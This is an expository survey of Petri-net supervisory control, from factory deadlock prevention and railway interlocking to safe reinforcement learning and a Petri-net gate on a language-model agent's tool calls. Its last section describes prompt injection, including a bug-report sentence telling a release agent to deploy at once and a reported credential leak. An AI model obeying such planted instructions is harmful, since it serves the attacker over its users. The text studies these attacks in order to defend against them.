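Suppose two robots stand between two machines. Robot 1 picks up parts of type X from machine 1 and passes them to robot 2, which delivers them to machine 2. Parts of type Y take the opposite route. Each robot can hold one part at a time, and the machines always have parts ready and room for new ones.

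| Transition | Takes a token from | Adds a token to |
|---|---|---|
| pick up X | 1 free | 1 holds X |
| pass X | 1 holds X, 2 free | 2 holds X, 1 free |
| deliver X | 2 holds X | 2 free |
| pick up Y | 2 free | 2 holds Y |
| pass Y | 2 holds Y, 1 free | 1 holds Y, 2 free |
| deliver Y | 1 holds Y | 1 free |

If robot 1 picks up an X and robot 2 picks up a Y, each must pass its part to the other, but neither has a free hand. Of the eight reachable markings, this is the only one in which no transition is enabled.

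A siphon is a set of places where every transition that puts a token into the set also takes one from it. An empty siphon stays empty, because any transition that could refill it needs one of its tokens to fire. In the robot cell, "1 free", "2 free", "2 holds X" and "1 holds Y" form a siphon. For example, "Pass X" adds tokens to "2 holds X" and "1 free", but it needs the token in "2 free". In the deadlock, all four places are empty. Each of the six transitions takes a token from one of them, so none can ever fire again.

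Conversely, if a net whose arc weights are all 1 deadlocks, it contains an empty siphon. In a deadlock, every transition has at least one empty input place. Any transition that would add a token to the set of all empty places would therefore also take one from it, so the set is a siphon.

Ezpeleta, Colom and Martínez (1993), in *A Petri net based deadlock prevention policy for flexible manufacturing systems*, used this connection to prevent deadlocks with added places. For each siphon S that can become empty, they add a monitor place V. As Chao (2011), in *A simple modification of deadlock prevention policy of S3PR*, explains, V starts with one token fewer than the siphon:

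M₀(V) = M₀(S) − 1

The siphon in the robot cell starts with two tokens, so V starts with one. "Pick up X" and "pick up Y" take this token, and "pass X" and "pass Y" return it. The net then has two place invariants:

M(S) + M(1 holds X) + M(2 holds Y) = 2

M(V) + M(1 holds X) + M(2 holds Y) = 1

Subtracting the second from the first gives M(S) = M(V) + 1, so the siphon always holds at least one token. V blocks only the two firings that lead to the deadlock, and the other seven markings remain reachable. V enforces an ordinary linear constraint, but the designer found it from the arcs, without listing any markings.

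In a larger cell, V acts like one more shared resource, so several monitor places can form a new siphon that may become empty. Ezpeleta and colleagues avoid this by making each part take its tokens from the monitor places when it enters the system, which is safe but wasteful because the part may not need the contested robot until much later. Chao counts 18 monitor places and 5,382 reachable markings under this policy for a cell with three robots and four machines.

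The number of siphons also tends to grow exponentially with the size of the net. *Elementary Siphons of Petri Nets and Their Application to Deadlock Prevention* (Li and Zhou, 2004) therefore adds places only for certain "elementary" siphons, in a way that also keeps the others from emptying. Chao combines this with taking tokens early in only one of two competing processes. The same cell then needs 6 monitor places and has 15,999 reachable markings, so the original policy forbids at least 10,617 markings that a deadlock-free system can allow.

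These calculations assume that the resources stay available. If robot 1 breaks down while it is free, the siphon loses a token, but V still lets robot 2 pick up a Y that it can never pass on. *A Novel Supervisory Control Algorithm to Avoid Deadlock in a Manufacturing System* (2024) uses monitor places to address such failures in a system with three production lines. When arc weights exceed 1, a siphon can also block transitions without being empty, because a place can hold a token and still have too few for a transition to fire. *Siphon-Based Deadlock Prevention of Complex Automated Manufacturing Systems Using Generalized Petri Nets* (Čapkovič, 2025) covers nets of this kind.

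A Petri net can also help choose an efficient schedule. In *Petri Net Modeling and Deadlock-Free Scheduling of Attachable Heterogeneous AGV Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) search for ways to schedule driverless transport vehicles of different types. Their net simulates each candidate schedule and prevents deadlocks. On real and artificial test cases, the resulting schedules were better than those of the policy in use at the site.

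### Locks in concurrent software

Programs deadlock much as robots do. A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a program runs at the same time, and a lock lets only one thread at a time use some shared data. Two threads deadlock if each holds a lock that the other is waiting for.

Wang, Kelly and colleagues, in *Gadara* (2008), present a tool that prevents these deadlocks in existing C programs. It works in three stages:

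1. Gadara translates the source code into a Petri net. Each block of code becomes a place, each jump between blocks becomes a transition, and a lock becomes a place with one token. Gadara then removes the code that has nothing to do with locks.
2. It looks for siphons that correspond to deadlocks and adds a monitor place for each. It repeats the search in case the new places have created new siphons.
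3. It replaces the affected lock requests in the program with requests that first take a token from the monitor place, in one indivisible operation. If there is no token, the thread waits.

Gadara can delay a thread's request for a lock, but it cannot control which branch the program takes. The arcs from its monitor places therefore lead only to lock requests.

Wang and colleagues tested the tool on OpenLDAP, a directory server with a known deadlock. In the faulty code, a thread takes lock A, takes lock B, releases A, and in some cases tries to take A again while still holding B. If another thread has taken A in the meantime and is waiting for B, neither can proceed. The monitor place admits one thread at a time to this code, even if lock A is free, and admits the next as soon as the first can no longer cause the deadlock. With a few pauses added to both versions to provoke the fault, the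 original server deadlocked within a minute, while the controlled version handled the same requests indefinitely.

They also tested a small message server of their own, PUBSUB, and the Apache web server:

| Program | Deadlocks that Gadara prevented | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|
| PUBSUB | faults added for the test | 18% lower throughput under heavy load; response time almost unchanged under light load |
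| OpenLDAP | one known and two previously unreported | negligible in normal use; 3–10% for changes to entries in a test designed to trigger the control code |
| Apache | none found | none, since Gadara added no control code |

Throughput in PUBSUB fell by the same amount whether or not the program contained a deadlock. Gadara analyses a program's branches but little of its data, so it could not distinguish the faulty versions from the correct one. For the same reason, it cannot always identify which lock a pointer refers to, and it represents all locks of one type by a single place. It may then delay threads that use different locks and could never block each other.

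Programmers can reduce such unnecessary delays by telling Gadara which locks a function still holds when it ends. For OpenLDAP, a programmer who did not know the code well annotated 21 functions in a little over an hour. That left four siphons, three of them real deadlocks and one a false alarm.

Gadara's guarantee covers only the locks in the model. If programmers write their own synchronisation code, they have to annotate it, and an incorrect annotation can leave a deadlock in place. Apache's bug database lists two deadlocks in communication between processes, which the guarantee doesn't cover because they involve no locks. Manual repairs can also fail, as when OpenLDAP's developers fixed the known deadlock in the next version but it returned in a later one after they added new code.

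### Interlocks on railways

Industrial control engineers use permissives, which are conditions that must hold before an action may start, and interlocks, which block an action while a dangerous condition holds. Railway signalling uses both to keep trains apart. A Petri net represents permissives as permit arcs and interlocks as inhibitor arcs.

Kaniecki and Piątkowski, in *A Modular Petri Net Model for the Interlocking Post Control System* (2025), model the Polish railway interlocking system. Each turnout, which sends trains onto one of two tracks, has one place for each position. One route requires turnout 8 to be in its normal position and turnout 9 to be reversed. The transition that locks this route tests both conditions with self-loops and puts a token into the route's place. While the token is there, inhibitor arcs from that place block the transitions that would move either turnout,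 so nobody can move them under a train. Kaniecki and Piątkowski have not yet connected the model to real signalling equipment.

The State Railway of Thailand has used Petri nets to check the interlocking tables that its contractors submit. An interlocking table lists, for every route through a station, which tracks must be clear, how the turnouts must be set and which other routes must not be in use. *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables* (Vanit-Anunchai, 2014) translates the table for Panthong station into a coloured net with places that receive a token if trains collide. A program generated every reachable marking for six starting situations, each with four trains approaching the station and up to three already at its platforms.

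No marking contained a collision, but in some markings no train could move. Two of the six situations always ended this way, and Vanit-Anunchai advises using emergency procedures carefully to resolve them. The table is meant to prevent collisions, and the signaller is responsible for keeping traffic moving.

The most useful finding was about flank protection, which guards against trains that pass a red signal. At Panthong, a train arriving on one route could overrun its stop signal and hit a train departing on another. The table therefore requires a turnout outside the arrival route to stay in a position that keeps the trains apart. The departing train needs the same turnout in the opposite position, so the two routes can no longer be used at the same time.

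These extra restrictions can hide mistakes elsewhere in the table. If the ordinary rules fail to list two routes as conflicting, flank protection may happen to exclude the combination, so the search finds no collision. Vanit-Anunchai therefore recommends first checking the ordinary rules without flank protection.

The proof also did not show whether flank protection works. Every train in the model stops at red signals, so the accidents that flank protection should prevent were unreachable with or without it. Vanit-Anunchai suggests removing a signal from the model so that a train can run past it. Collisions should then be reachable only without flank protection. The model also simplifies the trains, which have no length and occupy one section of track at a time.

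### Industrial controllers

Some safety functions have to start an action instead of blocking one. *Advanced Saturation-based Model Checking of Well-formed Coloured Petri Nets* (Vörös, Darvas and colleagues, 2014) examines a nuclear power plant function that uses nine sensor inputs to recognise a particular type of accident and start an emergency procedure. The procedure must start after every such accident and never without one. The first requirement is a liveness property, so blocking cannot enforce it, but analysing the net can check both requirements.

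The net has about 2.7 trillion reachable markings. Visiting them one by one at a million per second would take 31 days. Vörös and colleagues explored them all in 242 seconds with a decision diagram, a graph that stores a single copy of each part that many markings share. The diagram needed 1,587 nodes. Both requirements held, and the net had no deadlocks. Earlier tools had failed to cover the full set.

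Many industrial control programs run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), computers built to control machinery. One common notation for these programs consists of steps and transitions and is close to a Petri net. *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach* (2025) uses this similarity to compare an upgraded program with the original.

Engineers can also generate the controller from its requirements. *Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0* (Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that does this with automata instead of Petri nets. The tool computes a nonblocking supervisor, adds the supervisor's restrictions to the model as guards on controllable events, and generates PLC code. Its developers have worked with the chip-machine maker ASML, the medical-equipment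 maker Philips and the Dutch infrastructure agency Rijkswaterstaat. They provide 23 industrial and academic test models and say that complex systems still require faster synthesis.

After successful pilot projects, Rijkswaterstaat decided in 2025 to adopt the method for renovations of movable bridges and locks (Roos, 2025, *Rijkswaterstaat, TNO-ESI and TUE improve control requirements in tenders*). The agency is ready to make it standard in these renovations, according to IO+'s *Synthesis-Based Engineering for bridge and lock renovations* (2025). Before inviting bids, it will use synthesis to work out the control requirements, including what should happen when a sensor or motor fails. Contractors will still develop the control software. The synthesised logic is guaranteed to meet the requirements, but a contractor's program has that guarantee only if it behaves the same way.

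## Penalties, prohibitions and learning agents

A drawbridge controller follows rules that engineers chose in advance, whereas a learning system develops its own behavior by trying actions and keeping those that earn a high score. Its designer can lower the score whenever the system enters an unsafe state, which discourages that state but leaves it reachable. The designer can instead make the state unreachable by forbidding the steps that lead to it.

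Basir argues that only prohibition makes a system responsible, because no penalty can guarantee that the system will avoid a state it can reach. Part of this argument is sound, and experiments with learning agents give some evidence of the drawbacks of each approach.

### Value commitments as forbidden markings

Basir is concerned with harm that builds up from steps that are each acceptable. In one example, a public agency gives its caseworkers an automated risk score as advice. Following the score is quicker than questioning it, and becomes the safe choice once supervisors treat the score as standard. Caseworkers override it less often, the agency moves staff from reviews to processing, and it retrains the model on records that earlier scores helped to produce. People still have a formal right to appeal, but the agency no longer has the staff to hear them. No step breaks a rule, and the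 model's measured accuracy may improve throughout.

Checking each decision separately would miss this. Basir therefore proposes to describe the system and the institution around it as one Petri net, and to translate the parts of responsible design into parts of the net:

| Responsible design | Petri net |
|---|---|
| Value commitments | forbidden markings |
| Safeguards | guards, permit and inhibitor arcs, capacities, rate limits |
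| Auditing | counters and alarms that show how close the marking is to a forbidden one |
| Governance | authorised changes to the net |

Most of these devices are familiar from factory control. A rate limit, for instance, can be a monitor place that a clock refills at fixed intervals. The last row is different, and it weakens the guarantee. A proof of unreachability applies to one net. If the people in charge add a transition or take a marking off the forbidden list, someone has to repeat the proof, and nothing in the old net prevents a bad change.

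### The traffic-management example

Basir's main example is a city's adaptive traffic control. Its net has six places:

- vehicles queuing at critical junctions
- the signal plan in force
- the institution's reliance on automatic control
- the capacity to give emergency vehicles priority
- drivers' adaptation to the signals
- traffic data shaped by earlier control decisions

The six transitions are sensing the traffic, applying a signal or routing decision, making a learned policy the default, reducing manual oversight, drivers changing their routes, and retraining the controller on the collected data. A marking is forbidden if it meets three conditions at once:

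M(queue) ≥ q, M(reliance) ≥ r and M(emergency capacity) ≤ e

In such a state, traffic is jammed, emergency vehicles cannot get through, and the staff have come to depend on the controller that caused the jam.

Basir gives no values for q, r and e, adds no guards to the net and does not compute its reachable set. Anyone computing it would also have to correct the arrows. One runs from "reduce manual oversight" to the place for emergency capacity. Under the firing rule, that arc adds a token, but the accompanying text says this capacity falls. The arrows apparently show what influences what, which is not enough to determine which markings are reachable.

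With a corrected net, the designer would need to rule out only one of the three conditions, because the forbidden marking requires all of them. Queues are a poor choice because the software cannot stop cars from arriving. Emergency capacity is more promising. Suppose the emergency-capacity place starts with at least e + 1 tokens, and every transition that takes a token from it also has a permit arc requiring e + 2 tokens beforehand. Then at least e + 1 tokens always remain. This works only if the city can prevent every event that lowers the capacity, and while it can decide not to cut the staff who override the signals, it cannot prevent a power failure.

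### What the two theorems prove

Basir calls a marking admissible if it is not forbidden, and a system responsible if no forbidden marking is reachable. The first theorem is that a system is responsible if and only if the admissible set is invariant under its execution. If invariance here means that no run from the initial marking leaves the set, the theorem restates the definition of responsibility.

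The theorem is false if the term has its usual meaning in control theory, that no step from a marking in the set leads out of it. In the backup net with a monitor place, one admissible marking has A writing, no backup running and two tokens in "slack". From there, "start backup" can fire and lead to a forbidden marking. The net is still safe because it never reaches a marking in which "slack" holds two tokens while A is writing.

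Under the second, more substantive theorem, no objective or later correction can guarantee that a system in sustained operation will avoid a reachable forbidden state. This is plainly true of later correction, which starts after the state has occurred. For objectives, Basir reasons that a penalty changes how attractive a path is without removing it, and that a system which explores will give every remaining path some probability. A fixed policy that never takes the dangerous step would avoid the state, but then the policy acts as the prohibition, and someone has to verify it.

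Basir also makes a stronger claim, that sustained operation will eventually find a path to any reachable bad state. This does not follow. Let pₜ be the chance that the system enters the state in period t, given that it has not done so before. The chance that it never does is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If each pₜ is below 1, this product is zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite. So the outcome depends on how fast the chance shrinks. Here are three cases that all start at one in a million:

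| Chance in period t | Chance of having entered the state after a million periods | Chance of ever entering it |
|---|---|---|
| stays at one in a million | about 63% | 100% |
| one in a million, divided by t | about 0.0014% | 100% |
| halves every period | less than 0.0002% | less than 0.0002% |

In the second case, the system is certain to enter the state eventually, but the number of periods before the chance that it has done so reaches 63% has more than 400,000 digits. In the third case, the chances add up to two in a million, so the system will almost certainly never enter the state, although it could at any time.

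An agent that keeps trying random actions at a fixed rate can resemble the first case, while one that learns from penalties and explores less and less may resemble the third. Penalties can therefore be good enough, but the designer needs evidence that the chance of entering the state shrinks fast enough. A designer who can prove that the state is unreachable does not need this evidence, because the proof holds however the agent learns.

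### Guards and incentives

A similar distinction applies when several parties with their own interests share a system. Zhu (2026), in *Game Petri Nets*, attaches a small game to some of the places in a coloured net. The players' choices, and sometimes chance, determine which tokens the game produces, and these tokens determine which games can follow. Reachability in this model covers every output that any permitted strategy could produce.

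A guard can make a marking unreachable, whereas a payment or a fine only changes how likely the players are to produce each output. In one of Zhu's examples, decoys such as fake machines lower what an intruder in a computer network can expect to gain, but they do not make the real target unreachable.

To prove that a marking is out of reach, Zhu uses a Farkas certificate. Suppose that the forbidden markings are those with at least m(p) tokens in each place p. A certificate is a row of non-negative weights y that meets two conditions:

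- No firing increases the weighted sum y·M.
- The sum is larger at m than at the initial marking, so y·m > y·M₀.

No firing can increase the sum, so the net cannot reach a forbidden marking, which would require a higher sum. Fast linear programming solvers can find the weights.

For the backup net with a monitor place, the place invariant A + B + 2·backup + slack = 2 is such a certificate, because the sum would be at least 3 at any forbidden marking.

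The version with inhibitor arcs is just as safe but has no certificate, because those arcs leave the incidence matrix unchanged. A missing certificate therefore does not show that a net is unsafe. Zhu points out that a guard on token values can create a certificate, because it removes whole columns from the incidence matrix of the unfolded net.

Incentives cannot change which states are reachable, because the model counts a state as reachable even if getting there takes moves that no sensible player would make. Good incentives may produce an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone, where nobody causes harm. But there may be other equilibria, and players may not behave as the model assumes. A guard holds in all these cases, so it protects the designer against misjudging the players.

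### A traffic-light agent with a Petri net in its learning rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig (2024) trained such agents to control the lights at a simulated four-way junction.

The junction has eight lanes, two from each direction. The agent observes the number of cars in each lane and the longest waiting time there, 16 values in total. The lanes form four pairs that can have a green light together, such as the left turns from north and south. In the Petri net, each pair has a place for red and a place for green, and the agent's actions are the transitions between them, plus an action that does nothing. A further place, "Safe", allows only one pair to be green at a time. It plays the part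 of a monitor place for the constraint

green₁ + green₂ + green₃ + green₄ ≤ 1

Sachweh and colleagues wanted to compare two ways of teaching the agent this rule. The first uses a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. If action a earns the reward r and leads to state s′, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

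Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′. The designer can add a term to the reward that favours valid actions and penalises invalid ones.

The second method builds the net into this formula. The maximum covers only the actions whose transitions are enabled in s′, and the agent chooses only among enabled transitions when it acts. Without the restriction on the maximum, the agent might assign a high value to a state because of a move it cannot make there.

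They trained each kind of agent with 256 combinations of reward weights, for up to 15 million steps per run, and reported the two best of each kind. As baselines, they used two fixed light cycles that obey the net. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. These are averages over 200 simulations:

| Controller | Steps completed | Invalid actions proposed | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, first agent | 999.9 | 35.5% | 7.24 |
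| DQN, second agent | 994.5 | 39.1% | 7.56 |
| DQN with net, first agent | 1,000 | 0% | 6.56 |
| DQN with net, second agent | 1,000 | 0% | 6.89 |
| Fixed cycle, first version | 132.7 | 0% | 17.22 |
| Fixed cycle, second version | 395.3 | 0% | 24.51 |

The agents with the net had the shortest waiting times, so obeying the rule did not worsen their performance. Their 0% violation rate was guaranteed by design, because they could choose only valid actions.

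The 35% and 39% come from the two ordinary agents, whose rewards depended only on waiting times and included no penalty for invalid actions. Their reward settings gave the best traffic flow of all those tried. The table therefore compares the net with agents that were not taught the rule, so it does not show that penalties fail.

The invalid actions also caused no collisions, because in every run a wrapper around the simulation checked each action against the net and replaced invalid ones with a neutral action. An invalid proposal therefore did the agent little harm, and the agent may even have used such proposals to keep the current light green. That would explain why the agents still made so many after 15 million steps. They had learned to control the junction with the wrapper in place, so removing it after training would have left an unsafe controller.

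### Action masks

An action mask removes invalid actions before the agent chooses. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) uses one to schedule jobs in a simulated factory where new jobs arrive at random and machines break down. The simulation is a coloured, timed Petri net. At each decision, the net's guards determine which transitions may fire, and the mask hides the rest from the agent.

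The agent's neural network gives each action a score z, and the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^z. If three actions score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The mask forbids the first action by replacing its score with a very large negative number, which makes its probability effectively zero and raises the other two to about 73% and 27%. *Flexible Manufacturing Systems Intralogistics* (2026) applies the same method to factories with driverless vehicles and shared tools, giving a score of minus infinity to every transition whose guard is false.

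With a mask, the designer does not have to choose a penalty. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) makes this point about a warehouse where the agent must not store goods in a full lane or retrieve them from an empty one. Lassoued and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which penalties needed careful tuning and worked much worse as the number of possible actions grew.

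A mask also has a disadvantage. Because the agent never suffers from an invalid choice, it does not learn which choices are invalid, and it still needs the mask after training. Lassoued and colleagues therefore also try a penalty that works on the agent's probabilities instead of its reward. During training, they add to the quantity that the agent minimises

λ · (total probability of all invalid actions)

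where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent gradually learns to imitate the net's guards. They use this method for the scheduling rules and keep the hard mask for machine breakdowns, which are outside events that the agent has no reason to learn.

The imitation is only approximate, because e^z is greater than zero however low an action's score z is, so the agent can still choose an invalid action. If a trained agent gives the invalid actions a total probability of one in 10,000 at each decision, the chance that it chooses at least one of them in 1,000 decisions is about 10%. This matters little in a simulated schedule, but the designer would want to keep the mask for a dangerous action.

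A mask that applies only the enabling rule also does not check where a transition leads. In the robot cell from the factory example, "pick up Y" is enabled while robot 1 holds an X, even though firing it leads straight to a deadlock. The mask allows this step unless the designer has added the monitor place that prevents it.

### Shields

A shield guards against violations beyond the next step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute it before training from two finite automata, one describing the safety rule and the other a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. Together, the automata define a game that the environment wins if the rule is broken. Solving the game finds all states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, much as the fixed-point algorithm finds a supervisor's safe set. The shield then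 permits exactly those actions that keep the system in these states however the environment responds.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litres flow out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

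The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow and no outflow would fill the tank before the valve could close. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank can lose up to 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. The shield can therefore intervene well before the level looks dangerous. Computing the shield from a game with 602 states took less than a second.

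Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, like a mask. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The second kind also works with an agent that is already trained and has no information about the shield.

Both kinds of shield can force an action, which a supervisor that only refuses events cannot do. The agent has to act at every step, so leaving it only one safe action forces it to take that action. In the video game *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, the shield makes the submarine surface before its oxygen runs out. Refusing individual moves would not achieve this if the submarine could stay where it is instead.

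When a shield replaces an agent's action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from it. One option is to punish the proposed action, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever carrying it out. The other is to credit the proposed action with the reward that the replacement earned. Unsafe proposals can then remain part of the agent's best strategy, as probably happened with the traffic lights. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training in both cases, because the final policy may still include unsafe actions even if they were punished.

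They prove that the shield blocks an action only if taking it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. The safety guarantee also depends on the model, which must cover everything the real environment can do. If the environment departs from the model, the game counts as won and the shield no longer guarantees anything.

One experiment compared shielding directly with penalties. A robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9 × 9 grid in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. An unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never earned as much reward as a shielded agent, or even an unshielded one with ordinary penalties. Large penalties can make an agent too cautious to learn its task well. In a simulated driving task, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never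 crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same. These are small simulations with accurate models, so they show what a shield can do under favourable conditions.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

In many environments no action is completely safe. If a robot on a slippery floor has some chance of sliding in any direction, a strict shield may block every action near a ledge. Newer shields therefore limit the probability of harm.

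Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a tool that builds such shields from a model with known probabilities. It first computes the risk of each action in each state:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

The sum covers all possible next states s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ follows, and v(s′) is the lowest probability of an eventual violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If every action's risk exceeds δ, the shield permits those with the lowest risk, and can therefore permit a dangerous action.

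In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping towards one side. With a shield set to a threshold of 1% or 0.1%, it fell into the lava only a few times in training. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal fairly well but kept falling in. In a second test, the agent had to avoid an opponent. The threshold was zero, and the opponent in the model always made the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent learned the task quickly, while the unshielded one never learned to escape. TempestPy lists every state separately, so it works only for small models.

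The threshold limits the risk of each action, and these risks add up over a run. An agent that takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one violation. To limit the risk of a whole run, the thresholds have to shrink as the run gets longer.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, build this into their shield. It lets the agent act if the risk of its action, followed by a backup policy that tries only to stay safe, is below the threshold εₜ for that step. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. They prove that the probability of a violation is at most ε if the backup policy meets this limit from the start and

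ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … ≤ ε

As with the chances that a penalised agent enters a bad state, the sum has to stay finite. For a run of known length T, the designer can set every threshold to ε/T. For a run with no end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²)

With a total limit of 1%, this permits a risk of 0.61% at the first step, 0.15% at the second and only 0.00006% at the hundredth, so the agent is eventually allowed almost no risk. Dividing the limit equally among the steps is usually too strict as well, because most steps use little of their share. The paper therefore also describes a running budget, from which the shield subtracts only the immediate risk the agent has actually taken.

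They compared this shield with several penalty-based methods. Some of these adjust the penalty during training until the average cost of violations falls below a limit, but a single run can still exceed it. In small simulated environments, the shield almost always reached the required safety level, and most exceptions were in the larger ones. The other methods reached it less consistently, and when they did, they often earned less reward.

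The strength of the guarantee depends on where the probabilities come from. If the designer knows them, the guarantee holds from the first step of training. Goodall and Belardinelli also offer a version that estimates them from experience, but its guarantee applies only after many visits to every combination of state and action. A third version learns the risks directly, without a model, and its guarantee holds only once the estimates have converged. *ProSh* (2025), another model-free shield, likewise depends on how accurately it has learned to estimate risk. Such a shield is least reliable early in training, when the agent makes most of its mistakes.

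## A Petri net between a language model and its tools

Masks and shields work best when a designer can list the agent's possible actions in advance. A language model can write any text, and other software decides what to do with it. Gu and Zhu put a Petri net in that software. The model can propose any action at any time, but the action runs only if the net and its supervisor allow it.

### Tool calls and injected instructions

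A language model acts through tool calls, which are structured messages that name a tool and give its arguments, for example "start rollout" and the build to release. The model chooses a tool by reading the available descriptions, but only the surrounding software can run it, so that software can inspect each call first. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) intercepts every call before it reaches the tool and treats it as untrusted data, and Gu and Zhu do the same.

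They distrust the calls because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a file, a web page or a tool's output. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the effect as redirecting the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. According to *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026), an attacker can also hide instructions in a tool's description, where they can take effect even if the agent never uses that tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that an agent set up to sort public bug reports was prone to injection and left exposed a credential that someone used to publish an unauthorised version of the company's coding tool.

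Gu and Zhu's example is also about software releases. An agent prepares a patch, tests it, scans it for security flaws, and deploys it once a human has approved it. But a sentence hidden in the bug report tells the agent to deploy immediately.

A Petri net can determine whether the agent may deploy now because it records which steps have already happened and which approvals the agent has already used. The usual defences don't keep this record. A rule in the model's instructions is just more text alongside the attacker's. A classifier judges whether a message looks malicious, and a sandbox limits the damage. Access control determines who may deploy at all, but a permission, once granted, can usually be used repeatedly.

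### Four checks on every proposal

Gu and Zhu's agentic execution Petri net is a coloured net in which each transition has three labels: the action it represents, the party responsible for it (an agent, a human or the environment) and whether the trusted software can refuse it. That software holds the net and its current marking, and the language model cannot change either.

Suppose that the agent proposes to start a rollout, which puts a new release into service. The proposal has to pass four checks:

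1. It must map to a transition. The software looks for a controllable transition with the named action and with this agent as the responsible party. "Start rollout" matches one. "Approve" does not, because the human reviewer is responsible for that transition, so the agent cannot approve its own work.
2. A validator must accept the arguments. It checks conditions that token counts cannot express, such as whether the destination is on a list of permitted ones.
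3. The net must enable the transition. "Start rollout" needs an unspent approval, a free slot in the change window (a scheduled period for releases) and no freeze on releases.
4. The supervisor must permit the transition, which means that the next marking must lie in its safe set.

Let u be the proposal, M the current marking and t the transition that the software finds for u. With V for the validator's verdict, En(M) for the enabled transitions and S(M) for those the supervisor permits, the admission rule is

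Admit(u) = 1 exactly when t exists, V(u, t, M) = 1, t ∈ En(M) and t ∈ S(M)

If the proposal passes, the software runs the tool and fires the transition, which consumes the approval and the slot. The tool's result then fires an uncontrollable transition in the net and enters the model's input as text, which may contain another injection. If the proposal fails a check, the marking stays the same and the model receives an error message. It can then propose something else or retry the same call.

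The third and fourth checks catch different mistakes. The net describes everything the tools can do, including harmful things. It includes publishing a release during a freeze because the publishing tool would still work then. If an injected instruction leads the model to try this, the action passes the third check, and only the supervisor stops it, at the fourth. An attempt to deploy without an approval fails the third check because the token it needs is missing. Neither check depends on how the instruction is worded.

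### The release agent

The net for the release agent has 20 places and 18 transitions. After planning the patch, the agent runs the tests and the security scan in either order. If the results are good, it requests a review, and the reviewer approves or rejects the release. A bad result or a rejection ends the run.

An approved release goes out in two phases. The agent starts the rollout, and the deployment servers complete it without further action by the agent. The release is then staged, meaning it is ready but not yet live. A separate "publish" action makes it live.

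An incident can freeze all releases at any time, and another outside event can end the freeze. A single token, in either the "no freeze" or the "frozen" place, records whether a freeze is in effect. If a freeze begins during a rollout, the agent can abort the rollout. The forbidden markings are those in which a release went live during a freeze. A run counts as finished when the release is live, the agent has aborted the rollout, or a bad result or a rejection has ended the work.

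A run has 16 possible stages, and each can occur with or without a freeze, so the net has 32 reachable markings. Two of them are forbidden and six are finished.

### Why the rollout needs a second step

Gu and Zhu computed the maximally permissive safe and nonblocking supervisor for this net and for four simpler versions, in which a completed rollout goes live immediately, without a separate publishing step. In the table, "Safe" is the number of markings from which uncontrollable events alone cannot lead to a forbidden marking. "Can also finish" is the number of those left after the fixed-point algorithm removes the markings from which a run could get stuck.

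| Version of the net | Reachable | Safe | Can also finish | Reached under the supervisor | Can deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, supervisor can stop completion | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
| The same, with abort | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
| The same, with abort and an end to freezes | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| The same, but completion cannot be stopped | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
| Two phases, completion cannot be stopped | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

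In the simplest version, nothing ends a freeze. If an incident happens after the reviewer has approved the release, the agent holds an approval it can never use, and the run cannot finish. A rollout caught by the freeze also gets stuck, since completing it would be unsafe. The algorithm removes the four markings in which the agent holds an approval or a rollout is under way. To keep the net out of them, the supervisor has to block the approval itself, so the agent never deploys anything.

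Adding "abort" gives a trapped rollout a way to finish, so only the two markings with an unused approval still have to be removed. The agent still cannot deploy, because every deployment requires an approval. If freezes can end, an approval can stay unused until the freeze is over. The algorithm then removes only the two forbidden markings, and the agent can deploy.

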